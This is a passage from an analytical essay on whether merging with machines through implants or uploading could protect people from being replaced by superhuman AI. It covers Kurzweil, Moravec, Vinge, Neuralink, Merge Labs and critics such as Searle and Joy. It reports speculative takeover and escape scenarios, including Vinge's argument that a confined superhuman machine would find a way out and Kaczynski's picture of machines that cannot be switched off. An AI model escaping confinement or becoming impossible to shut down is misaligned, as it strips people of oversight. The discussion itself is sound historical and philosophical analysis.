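Kurzweil's conversation with Molly gives some idea of what exclusion would be like. She is kind to him and says that almost nothing is truly beyond a MOSH's comprehension. While they talk, she also composes a symphony, at a tempo he could not follow and partly in frequencies he could not hear. He asks how her theory of personal identity could hold up if the authorities secretly kept a copy of a mind that wanted to die. She tells him he wouldn't understand, then admits that she is confused herself. Composers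 on her side write music that a MOSH could enjoy, but they do it for the challenge of working within the limits of an old mind. When Kurzweil suggests playing it to actual MOSHs, Molly finds the idea interesting but says that MOSHs are no longer easy to find.

MOSHs do have legal protection. Molly says her side respects them and is required to anyway, "since the grandfather legislation". A grandfather clause lets people who already have some status keep it after the rules change, and here the status is having a biological mind. She describes the law as part of a programme to protect "our whole birth-right". Kurzweil did not say whether MOSHs vote, own land or receive an income, or who would enforce the law if an enhanced mind broke it. The law appears only in the dialogue. In the main text of the chapter, he wrote that the rights and powers of the different kinds of mind were still a primary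 political issue, although machines had already secured their basic rights.

Moravec's humans on Earth would at least have the vote, which would give them some formal control over their own protection while the arrangement lasted. Kurzweil's MOSHs rely on the goodwill of minds that can outthink them. It would be some comfort that a few of those minds remembered being human, but if the minds also make the law, as seems likely, they could repeal the MOSHs' legal protection.

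Merging with machines does not make a person secure or free either. Regulations require at least three backup copies of every mind, none more than ten minutes old, and the authorities must hold one of them. A person therefore cannot die without permission, and a movement demands the right to destroy all one's copies. Molly, who lives on the Web, also mentions that 90 per cent of its capacity disappeared fifteen years earlier and that nobody ever adequately explained it. Wealth still varies among the enhanced. Molly puts herself at about the eightieth percentile, but she still has to budget, and the year before she could afford barely a third of the five thousand ventures she wanted to invest in.

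The campaign for the right to die comes from the old opponents of technology. In 2029 a loose movement called Remember York, named after the 1813 trial of the Luddites in that city, opposes neural implants and brain scanning. It has enough influence on the census commission to keep the definition of a human narrow. By 2099 the York groups have themselves merged with machines and turned to the cause of individual freedom. Only the followers of the Florence Manifesto, which Kaczynski wrote in prison in the story, are still committed to remaining MOSHs. No one forced the others to merge. But Molly recently heard one of the Florence leaders speak in an old MOSH language, and she is sure the woman has at least one implant.

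## Could merging protect people from being replaced?

Most people in Kurzweil's forecast merge with machines because they want what the machines can do. Other writers gave a defensive reason for merging. They expected superhuman machines to arrive whatever anyone did, and thought people could hold their own only by becoming part machine themselves. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone will create superhuman intelligence, because nobody can afford to leave it to a rival.
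2. If that intelligence takes the form of separate machines, they may push people aside, by force or simply by outcompeting them.
3. People who absorb each new ability into their own minds as it appears never face a separate, stronger party. As the Extropian Max More said of the machines, "They become part of us."
4. Researchers should therefore hasten the merger, and connect people to computers before anyone builds a machine that surpasses them on its own.

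According to step 3, people will be neither weaker than the machines nor separate from them. A merger could achieve one of these without the other. A woman whose brain does a billionth of the thinking in a machine mind is not separate from it, but she may be too small a part to influence it. Someone with only a modest implant may fully control her own mind and still lose her livelihood to a machine with no human in it.

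The argument also depends on two conditions. Brain-computer interfaces have to improve as fast as separate machines do, or machines will be able to replace people before people can merge with them. A person joined to a machine also has to stay competitive with a machine working alone, or rivals will gain by using machines without people.

### Vinge's easier road

Vinge set out most of this reasoning in 1993. He thought every advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did, and argued that the readers would surely find a way out within some years of their own time. He thought rules built into the machine's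 mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be effective would make it less able than an unrestricted machine, which competition would favour.

If nobody could prevent or confine superhuman intelligence, people might at least influence which kind came first. Vinge favoured research on IA, which he thought "a much easier road" than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in developing a mind, so extending a human mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then building one from nothing. For precedents in biology, he cited A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals and Lynn Margulis's argument that cooperation between organisms drives much of evolution.

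Some of the projects Vinge proposed needed only an ordinary computer science department. Programs for hard search problems could draw on a human partner's intuition, decision-support systems could take guidance from their users as well as give it, and local networks could make a team more effective than its members. He also considered direct links to the brain. He thought a slow link was feasible because the brain learns so flexibly that surgeons might not need to choose the target neurons precisely. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow a million bits per second, but only with a detailed knowledge of the visual system and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes.

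Adding a fast new channel to the brain would be much harder still. Vinge suspected that the channel would have to be in place while the brain was forming, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos. This is a serious problem for the argument that merging would protect people, because the people it is supposed to protect already have adult brains.

Vinge had hoped to find that IA was clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he had not. IA would give superhuman powers to creatures that evolved to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". Moravec had the same fear about uploaded people, which is why he wanted them off the planet.

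Twelve years later, in slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) still found IA attractive. He thought it might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached, which could allow some thought and control even if it didn't slow anything down. He also passed on an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who feared IA because of the "bloody baggage" that people carry in their brains. Gannis said that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

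Vinge proposed encouraging public research on intelligence amplification (IA), since nobody could ban secret military work. He also wanted to spread the benefits as widely as possible, since humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one person. These remedies would make it harder for one amplified person to dominate everyone else, but they would not make amplified people gentler.

Brain implants would also take time. In the same talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence lasts years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. That would be too little time to recover from brain surgery, let alone learn to use an implant. Merging can therefore protect people only if the takeoff is soft or they have already merged when it starts.

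### Warwick's arm and Brooks's robot-people

Warwick went from warning about machine rule to experimenting on himself within about a year. The 1998 capsule showed only that a building could recognise a man with a transmitter in his arm. In March 2002, surgeons in Oxford placed an array of 100 electrodes in the median nerve of his left arm, where it stayed for about three months. Warwick used signals from the nerve to steer a wheelchair and, from New York, to open and close a robot hand in Reading. An ultrasonic sensor also sent pulses to the nerve, and he learned to judge distances from them while blindfolded. His wife, Irena, had simpler electrodes in her arm, and the two exchanged pulses by moving their hands.

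*I, Cyborg*, Warwick's 2002 book about these experiments, presents them as the beginning of a defence, because people who upgraded themselves could keep up with intelligent machines. He expected those who refused to become a kind of subspecies. His version of the argument therefore protects only the people who merge. The rest might take orders from cyborgs, much as the labourers of 2050 in his earlier book took orders from machines.

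Warwick's experiment is only weak evidence that merging would protect people from being replaced. He showed that a healthy person's nerve can carry commands out and simple sensations in, but the electrodes were in his arm rather than his brain, and they did not help him think faster or understand more.

Rodney Brooks, who directed the artificial-intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a calmer case in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). He regarded people as a kind of machine and saw no reason in principle why robots could not match them. But he did not expect robots to take over, because people would have changed by the time robots were capable of it. People were already putting robotic technology into their bodies, such as cochlear implants and advanced artificial limbs, and he expected this to continue. They would then have both the best available machinery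 and their biological inheritance, which he thought would keep them a step ahead of pure robots.

Warwick saw an emergency, but Brooks expected the protection to come as a by-product of medicine and consumer demand. His conclusion holds only if the biological part adds something that the machinery lacks. Brooks had a reason to think it does, because he suspected that researchers' models of living things were missing some basic idea. If he was right, a human with a machine might always beat a machine alone, unless somebody finds the missing idea. Engineers could then build it into robots too, and the biological part would need some other advantage for merging to protect people.

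### The slowest part of the pair

Critics of merging argue that the human part would become a bottleneck. Vinge's story about slow masters and a fast prisoner applies to a brain and its implant as well as to a jailer and a machine. Suppose that a machine works a million times faster than a person, and that one step in every hundred has to pass through the person's brain. The machine finishes its ninety-nine steps almost at once and then waits. Computer designers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this situation. If *h* is the share of steps that the person must do and *s* is the machine's speed relative to hers, then

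speed of the pair, relative to the person alone = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

With *h* at 0.01 and *s* at a million, the pair works about a hundred times faster than the person alone. The machine alone would be a million times faster, so giving her 1 per cent of the work makes the pair about ten thousand times slower than a rival without a human. A faster machine would barely help, because the pair's speed can never exceed 1/*h* times hers, which here is a hundred times.

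A better connection to the brain would not solve this if the brain is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements of how fast people process information. A skilled typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for speech, video games and memory contests, although the senses take in about a billion bits per second. They predicted that a person with a brain implant would also communicate at about ten bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

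Zheng and Meister were criticising Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. At Neuralink's first public presentation, in July 2019, Musk said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a high-bandwidth connection would give them the option of merging with it. Social Capital, an investment firm, has used the same two numbers as Zheng and Meister to argue for Neuralink. It compares people to someone who has fibre-optic internet but can reply only through a 1990s dial-up modem. On this view, the fingers and mouth are the slow part, and electrodes could bypass them.

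The dispute is about whether the main delay is in the brain or the muscles. If the brain forms complete thoughts faster than the muscles can express them, an implant could help a great deal. If the brain can settle on only one thing at a time, an implant will have little more to transmit. Typing, speaking and memorising make very different demands on the body but happen at similar rates, which favours the second view, held by Zheng and Meister. But all such tests measure actions, so they can't rule out faster thinking that never reaches the muscles.

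The best reply to the bottleneck objection is that the brain, though slow, could do a job that needs little speed. A merged person could choose the goals and leave the machine to work out how to reach them, just as the owner of a company does not check every invoice. If only one step in a million needed her attention, then by Amdahl's law the pair would run at half the speed of the machine alone, and good judgement about goals might make up the difference.

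Chess gave this reply some early support. Vinge had wanted tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played a match of this kind in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In an open tournament in 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters by managing their programs well. Since then, chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

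Evidence from other tasks points the same way. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Teams tended to outperform their better member when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. The experiments used software from 2023 or earlier and involved no implants, so they are an imperfect guide to merged minds. But if merged minds follow the same pattern, merging would give people little protection against machines more capable than any human.

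Restricting the brain to choosing goals also weakens the promise that people will not be separate from the machines. The fewer decisions a person's brain makes, the more she has to trust the machine to pursue her goals when she is not watching. She would have to trust a separate machine in the same way, and if engineers could make one trustworthy, she would not need to merge with it to be safe. She could keep more control by replacing the slow parts of her brain with faster ones, but Moravec, who expected uploaded people to do this to compete, did not think the result would still be human.

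### What implants could do by late 2026

Implants have not advanced quickly enough to meet the first condition. Kurzweil was roughly right that they would still be used mainly by disabled people in 2019, but he also expected most people to have them during the 2020s. Hundreds of thousands of people now have cochlear implants, but devices that let people operate a computer by thought are still experimental.

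Neuralink's trials are still small. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French compilation of the company's own announcements, lists three people with its implant in 2024 and twenty-one by late January 2026, in trials across the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2026 the company reported more than thirty and announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, which provides the main evidence for an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026) explained in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency had approved the trial, not the implant. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, may be eligible for the trial.

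The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of him, reports that in January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. When he thinks about where he wants a cursor to go, software turns the activity of his neurons into a command. Some of the threads later retracted. Neuralink says it made corrections, got a better signal in eighteen of the next twenty participants, and has recorded no serious adverse effects from the device.

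Participants use the implant to operate computers and phones, and one fed himself with a robotic arm. Some have typed up to forty words a minute by assigning ten letters to ten imagined fingers. The goal of a newer trial is to generate speech for people who have lost it. These abilities are very valuable to someone who cannot move or speak, but the implant does not restore movement to the body or, so far, give anyone a mental ability that healthy people lack.

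In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for controlling a cursor, and claimed that this was better than most able-bodied people can do. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat noted in a Kannada report that nobody had independently checked the comparison. The company had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, over 9,000 of them from the first participant, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Users have to keep recalibrating the software because the signals from their neurons drift. The new model cut this for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Neuralink also adapted one participant's model for another by changing only 1 per cent of it, and the adapted model outperformed the second participant's existing software.

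Another company, Paradromics, claims a much higher figure in *Think Fast*. It reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second for its implant on SONIC, a benchmark that the company designed and has invited competitors to use. That figure describes how much information the device can carry, not how fast a patient has worked with it.

| | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| An able-bodied person with a mouse, by Neuralink's figures | 8 to 10 |
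| A skilled typist, by Zheng and Meister's estimate | about 10 |
| Neuralink's record for cursor control, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| The slow brain link that Vinge thought feasible in 1993 | 100 |
| Paradromics's implant on the company's own benchmark | over 200 |
| Vinge's connection to the optic nerve | about 1,000,000 |
| Information reaching the brain from the senses | about 1,000,000,000 |

Neuralink's best user can move a cursor roughly as well as a healthy person can by hand. But moving a cursor is a poor test of whether people think at ten bits per second, because the user still has to look at the screen, find the target and choose it. Those steps might take just as long with a perfect implant.

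The number of electrodes is a more obvious limit. According to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a thousand electrodes can capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Aleph sells a competing approach, but it reasonably explains that a few electrodes in the right place are enough for a narrow task like moving a cursor, whereas thoughts are distributed all over the brain. Its own method sends ultrasound through the skull to map blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. In June 2026 the company published what it called the most detailed image of the blood vessels in a living human brain. The image shows where blood flows, which is still far from reading thoughts or sending them into the brain.

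Meanwhile AI has become cheaper very quickly. Sam Altman, who has a commercial interest in this trend as chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year (Altman, 2025). By his figures, the price per token, which is a fragment of a word, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If Paradromics's comparison is right, Neuralink's first published results were below ten bits per second, so two more years of work improved the cursor rate modestly.

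Price and bit rate measure different things, and implants have improved in other ways. The number of Neuralink participants grew about tenfold in two years. But it would take many more such increases to cover even a small country, and new users of Altman's machines do not need surgery.

### Brain maps and simulations

A person could also merge by uploading, which requires a scan of her brain. Kurzweil expected sufficiently detailed scans by 2029. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many.

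Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986. The fly map, finished thirty-eight years later, has about 460 times as many neurons, which works out to one doubling roughly every four years. Getting from the fly to a human would take another nineteen doublings, or about eighty years at that pace. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and software that traces neurons automatically has made the work much faster, but Kurzweil's date would still require all nineteen doublings in five years.

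Storage would be a problem too. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is about a million times larger. The researchers also had to cut the tissue into thousands of thin slices, so the method cannot scan a living person's brain.

Simulations are much further along than scans. In 2025 American and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with about ten million neurons, and other groups have run simplified models with tens of billions. Researchers fill in most of the connections in these larger models from averages and general rules, so the models contain no individual's memories. Moravec and Kurzweil based their timetables mainly on the growth of computing power, which has gone roughly as they hoped. But an upload also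 needs the details of one particular brain, which faster processors do not supply.

### The argument since 2017

Altman revived the argument that merging would protect people in a December 2017 blog post called "The Merge". He wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces were all going to happen, and that merging was "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better to have a single team whose members care about one another. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed.

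Altman also believed that the merge had already begun, because phones controlled what people did, social media how they felt, and search engines what they thought. He thought it might continue through electrodes in the brain, or that everyone might "just become really close friends with a chatbot". If this counts as merging, the first condition is easy to meet, because improvements in AI reach users without any new interface. But people who follow instructions from their phones have not become part of the intelligence that produces those instructions. Altman said that he struggled to resist the algorithms himself, and a merger in which AI controls people is hard to distinguish from people losing to AI.

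Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, doubted that the merge had started and pointed out that Altman assumed the machines "will want to bring us with them". A close friendship with a chatbot protects someone only if the chatbot, or whoever runs it, still cares about her after it no longer needs her.

Kurzweil restated his forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), whose subtitle is *When We Merge with AI*. He still expected AI to reach human level in 2029. His keynote essay of 2000 had also predicted nanobots in people's brains by 2029, but in the new book they enter the brain and connect it to computers during the 2030s. On his revised timetable, separate machines match people several years before people can merge with them. He expects the machines to keep improving during those years, when the merger was supposed to protect people.

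Some writers still argue for merging quickly. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine how people will keep their "collective grasp on the world" without new technology besides AI, and it includes the "accelerated fusion of man and machine" in what they need. According to the introduction to Vance's profile of Arbaugh, Musk has not given up on the idea of merging either.

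Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is the most direct attempt to build the technology the argument requires. It went public with its plans in January 2026, with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quoted the company as saying it was thinking "in decades rather than years".

In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the founders said they want to reach far more neurons than electrodes can, without putting anything solid into brain tissue. Ultrasound can penetrate many centimetres, whereas the most ambitious electrodes go in a few millimetres. Sumner Norman, one of the founders, said ultrasound can resolve details a tenth of a millimetre across. That is too coarse to pick out single neurons, so the company hopes to add proteins that attach to neurons and make their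 activity detectable with ultrasound. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

Most of this technology is not yet usable. The founders would not say how the proteins would get into the brain, though Core Memory presumed they would use gene therapy. No current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a sufficient dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The company will begin with patients, as its competitors have. Norman said that restoring lost functions and creating new ones "live on a continuum".

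Alex Blania, another founder, said they had consulted every kind of scientist they could think of and concluded that no existing approach was "on the path to get us where we need to be". Blania has an obvious reason to play down Neuralink and other existing approaches, but he also believes in merging, and he was describing the field after ten years of Musk's investment in it. He considers such a device as important as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, because he thinks it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience of the world. That is a reason to want a merger even if AI poses no threat, so it does not depend on winning a race.

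OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives a similar reason, describing brain–computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. It does not mention preventing machines from displacing people. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) is closer to the older argument, describing investors who expect AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Altman's public language has also softened. On 1 May 2026, according to The Nation (2026), he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them".

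OpenAI also expects AI to speed up the work at Merge Labs by helping with the bioengineering and interpreting noisy brain signals. This is the best reason to think that interfaces could still catch up, but it means that very capable AI has to come first. Altman made the same assumption in "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. He suggested that once progress was fast enough, a breakthrough in materials science one year might lead to true high-bandwidth interfaces the next, and that some people would then "plug in". What he thought might be the best path to a good future began with guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, followed by making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not mention merging as part of it. If superintelligence has to help invent the interface, people will have to live alongside it before they can merge with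 it, and something else will have to keep them safe during that time.

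## Did contemporaries see a real difference between the endings?

Most writers who compared the two endings between 1999 and 2001 did not think merger offered much of an escape from replacement. Reviewers who read Kurzweil's and Moravec's books together had similar complaints about both. Joy opposed both endings and wanted to stop the research that could lead to either. Max More defended the distinction most firmly, because he found Moravec's future frightening and Kurzweil's attractive. Some of the disagreement was factual, such as whether a computer can be conscious. Much of the rest depended on whether a writer was thinking about the human species or about individual people.

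### Two joint reviews

Reviewing Kurzweil's and Moravec's books in *Nature*, Casti thought they told "much the same tale" in different ways. Kurzweil concentrated on machine intelligence and how people would connect to it, while Moravec spent many pages on the development of robots before reaching some of the same speculations. Casti opened the review by noting that about 99 per cent of all species that have ever lived are extinct. He wrote that if Kurzweil and Moravec were right, *Homo sapiens* was also nearly finished as the planet's leading intellect.

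Casti did notice that Kurzweil offered some reassurance. Readers might worry that machines would keep humans as pets, but Kurzweil expected people to evolve alongside the machines and finally merge with them. "Isn't that comforting?" Casti asked. The question is surely sarcastic, though he did not say what was wrong with Kurzweil's reassurance. The most likely reason is that he was concerned with which species would lead the world intellectually. Biological humans lose that position in both books, so merging makes no difference by that measure. He had also just written that conscious computers would evolve away from people physically, emotionally and cognitively, so anyone who merged with them later would be joining something quite unlike herself.

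But Casti's measure does not distinguish between a species losing first place while all its members live and losing it while they all die. He came closer to addressing the fate of individuals when he discussed uploading in Moravec's book. If people moved into the robots that Moravec called humanity's children, "we will become our children and live for ever". Casti called this either a nightmare or a utopian fantasy and told readers to choose.

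Robert Killheffer did see a difference when he reviewed the same two books, along with a collection of essays by Arthur C. Clarke, in *Fantasy and Science Fiction* (Killheffer, 1999). He had always championed artificial intelligence and had cheered for Deep Blue against Kasparov, so he expected the books to inspire him. Instead, he found Moravec's distant future more radical and more worrying than Kurzweil's. Moravec thought robots might displace people from existence, but this did not alarm him much because he expected them to treat their makers gently. Killheffer agreed with the argument in principle but could not accept it emotionally. He had grown up on stories of people travelling to the stars, and in Moravec's future machines would go instead.

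Kurzweil's future troubled him too, "to a lesser extent". He noticed that the Molly of 2099 can simulate an old-style human personality but no longer is one. He also asked why anyone would want the future that either book described. He thought Kurzweil relied too heavily on inevitability and said almost nothing about what uploading would cost or who could afford it. Plenty of people who were not Luddites would find it too adventurous, he thought, and people might decide not to build Moravec's robots, or might make sure that the robots never took over.

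Killheffer's appeal to choice works better against merger than against replacement. A person can refuse to upload on her own, but preventing replacement requires the cooperation of everyone who could build the robots. Even refusing to upload may leave her worse off if most other people accept, because she then becomes one of Kurzweil's MOSHs, living under the protection of minds she cannot understand.

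Killheffer preferred Clarke's essays because Clarke kept asking what the future was for, but Clarke had not settled on one ending either. In 1962 he wrote that the machine was going to take over, and asked why a species should expect to be immortal when no individual is. Ten years later he imagined people living on an Edenic Earth while the machines pursued a culture of their own. By 1995 he was complaining that people were enslaved to their Walkmans, and said it "would serve us right" if the machines unplugged humanity.

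### Searle and the unconscious upload

The philosopher John Searle raised a more basic objection in "I Married a Computer", his April 1999 review of Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books. He accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power for the sake of argument, but denied that any amount of computing power would make a machine conscious. If he was right, everyone who uploaded might die in the process.

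Searle's reasoning rested on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he first published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the symbols and passes back the ones the book prescribes. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot give it understanding either. For the review he invented a chess version, in which a man wins games by looking up symbols without knowing that they stand for chess pieces.

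Searle thought that expecting consciousness from a simulated brain, however detailed, was the same mistake as expecting a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza. Kurzweil had predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would come to believe them. Searle replied that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

He warned that anyone thinking of uploading should ask whether the new hardware would be conscious. He did not apply this warning to the choice between merger and replacement, but it clearly applies. If computation does not produce consciousness, the uploaded Molly talks like the original but has no experiences. If everyone uploaded, unconscious machines with human names and memories would take the place of all people, so merger by uploading would be a voluntary form of replacement.

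Searle's argument that running a program isn't enough to make a machine conscious rules out the hopeful ending, merger, but makes replacement no less likely. An unconscious robot could outbid a person for land as easily as a conscious one.

Searle's objection to uploading applies less to implants, because a person with an implant still has the brain that makes them conscious. Searle agreed that implants for Parkinson's disease have a real effect on the brain. Kurzweil asked what would then prevent surgeons from gradually replacing the whole brain. Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain, provided it duplicated whatever powers of neurons cause consciousness. But he pointed out that the hardware would then matter, whereas Kurzweil had written that people would become software and could run on any hardware they liked.

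Kurzweil replied in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in May. He said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, which was more than a simulation, just as a properly designed artificial stomach could digest pizza while a simulated one could not. He also argued that the man in the Chinese Room was only one component, like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding belonged to the whole system. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. *Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software* (Angelica, 2001), a mailing-list post, quoted from a longer reply in which Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would show that human brains understand nothing either.

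Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" could mean that an artificial brain behaved like the original, or that it also caused the same experiences. His pocket calculator was equivalent to him at producing answers to sums, but it did not have the conscious thoughts he had while working them out. He added that the room as a whole could no more get from symbols to their meanings than the man could.

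The artificial stomach is a poor example for Kurzweil because it digests real food with real chemistry. It duplicates what a stomach does, and Searle demanded the same kind of duplication from an artificial brain. The point about neurons is stronger, since a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands. But Searle admitted he could not prove that a computer was not conscious, and Kurzweil thought objective measurement could never detect subjective experience. If both were right about this, nobody could test an upload to find out whether the person had survived.

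Moravec sided with Kurzweil against Searle. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) complained to the editor that Searle had brought out his "hoary" Chinese Room again, and blamed old philosophical intuitions that conflicted with the new sciences of mind. Moravec, though best known for replacement, was thus defending the assumption that machines can have minds, which merger by uploading depends on. He needed that assumption too, because he hoped to think of the robots as humanity's children, and that is much harder if they have no inner life.

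Two other computer scientists doubted the forecasts for different reasons in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*. David Gelernter said that a mind is unlike software because it cannot move from one person's brain to another's, as software can between computers. This objection does not quite apply to Kurzweil's proposal, which was to run each mind on a machine modelled on that person's own brain. Raj Reddy, of Carnegie Mellon, rejected the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec because he did not believe that society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities. Companies have since spent far more than that on AI meant to exceed those abilities.

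### Joy's two dreams

Joy's alarm began in the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil and Searle argue in a hotel bar at a technology conference. As Joy remembered it, Kurzweil said that people were going to "become robots or fuse with robots or something like that", and Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil then gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, in which he predicted that people who became one with robotic technology would gain near immortality. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

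The passage that troubled Joy most was one Kurzweil had quoted from Kaczynski, whose name appeared only on the next page. Kaczynski had described a future controlled by a ruthless elite, but also one in which nobody seizes power. In the second, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the passage.

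Kaczynski sorted futures by who controls the machines, and he did not include merger. Yet the drift into dependence on machines that he described resembles Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, when machines review every significant decision and few people have merged very far. A reader of Kurzweil's book could therefore see Kaczynski's fear coming true within the utopia it describes.

Joy read Moravec's *Robot* at about the same time and thought it supported Kaczynski surprisingly well. He quoted its comparison with the Isthmus of Panama. After the isthmus joined the Americas, northern placental mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected superior robots to affect people in the same way in a completely free market. Joy took him to mean that humans "clearly face extinction". This is a fair summary of what Moravec expected in the end, though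 it is blunter than the passage, in which Moravec added that taxes on robot industries could support people in style, "perhaps for a long while".

Joy then described two dreams of robotics. In the first, intelligent machines do all the work and people live in leisure. Joy drew on Moravec to show that people might not survive their encounter with a superior robot species. In the second, "we will gradually replace ourselves with our robotic technology" and become nearly immortal by uploading. Joy was describing Kurzweil's merger as a kind of replacement.

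He asked how likely it was that uploaded people would be "ourselves or even human". It seemed far more likely to him that a robot's existence would not be like a human one in any sense people understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He rejected both Kurzweil's assurance that people would live on in the machines and Moravec's suggestion that the machines would be humanity's offspring.

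Joy's question raises two doubts. An upload might be a different person from the original, or it might be the same person but no longer human. Moravec had already conceded the second for any uploaded mind that adapted enough to compete. Joy gave both doubts only as his impression, without arguing for them. But he had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and he thought engineers overestimated their ability to design things. That experience gave him reason to be cautious about uploading, where a software fault could damage someone's mind.

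Joy thought uploading might not be worth the risk, even if it worked. Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all produce things that copy themselves, and small groups might be able to use them with knowledge alone. Everyone would share the risk, including people with no wish to live forever. He quoted Kurzweil's estimate that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which did not reassure him. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to give up the most dangerous research. This would prevent both merger and replacement, so Joy had little need to decide which was worse.

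### More's charge against Joy

Max More replied to Joy in May 2000 in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He thought Joy had relied on Moravec because Moravec's picture of artificial intelligence was the most frightening. More wrote that Joy "never discusses" Kurzweil's scenario, which More considered very different and more plausible. In it, people gradually add computers and robotics to themselves until they are superhumanly intelligent, and "Moravec's apartheid of human and machine" gives way to the integration of biology and technology.

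The charge is false as More stated it. Joy began with Kurzweil's talk of fusing with robots, asked his friend Danny Hillis about merging, discussed it as the second dream of robotics, and near the end explained his "problem with Kurzweil's dream". More had evidently read at least some of this, since he quoted the line about fusing with robots and complained that Joy's comments on losing our humanity were "frustratingly offhand". He also wrote that Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking with Moravec. Kurzweil was actually talking with Searle, and More left out Searle's objection that robots could not be conscious.

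But "offhand" is a fair description of Joy's doubts about merger, which take up only a few sentences and concern uploading. He mentioned implanted computers in passing, as an early sign of what was coming. He did not consider someone who keeps her own brain, adds to it over thirty years and is never copied. Nor did he answer the argument that merging would protect people from the machines.

More's word "apartheid" fits Moravec's plan to reserve Earth for humans, but Moravec would let anyone cross over and join the machines in space. Kurzweil's integrated society is also divided, between MOSHs (Mostly Original Substrate Humans) and everyone else. The contrast More drew is exaggerated because he compared the harshest feature of Moravec's future with the most attractive feature of Kurzweil's.

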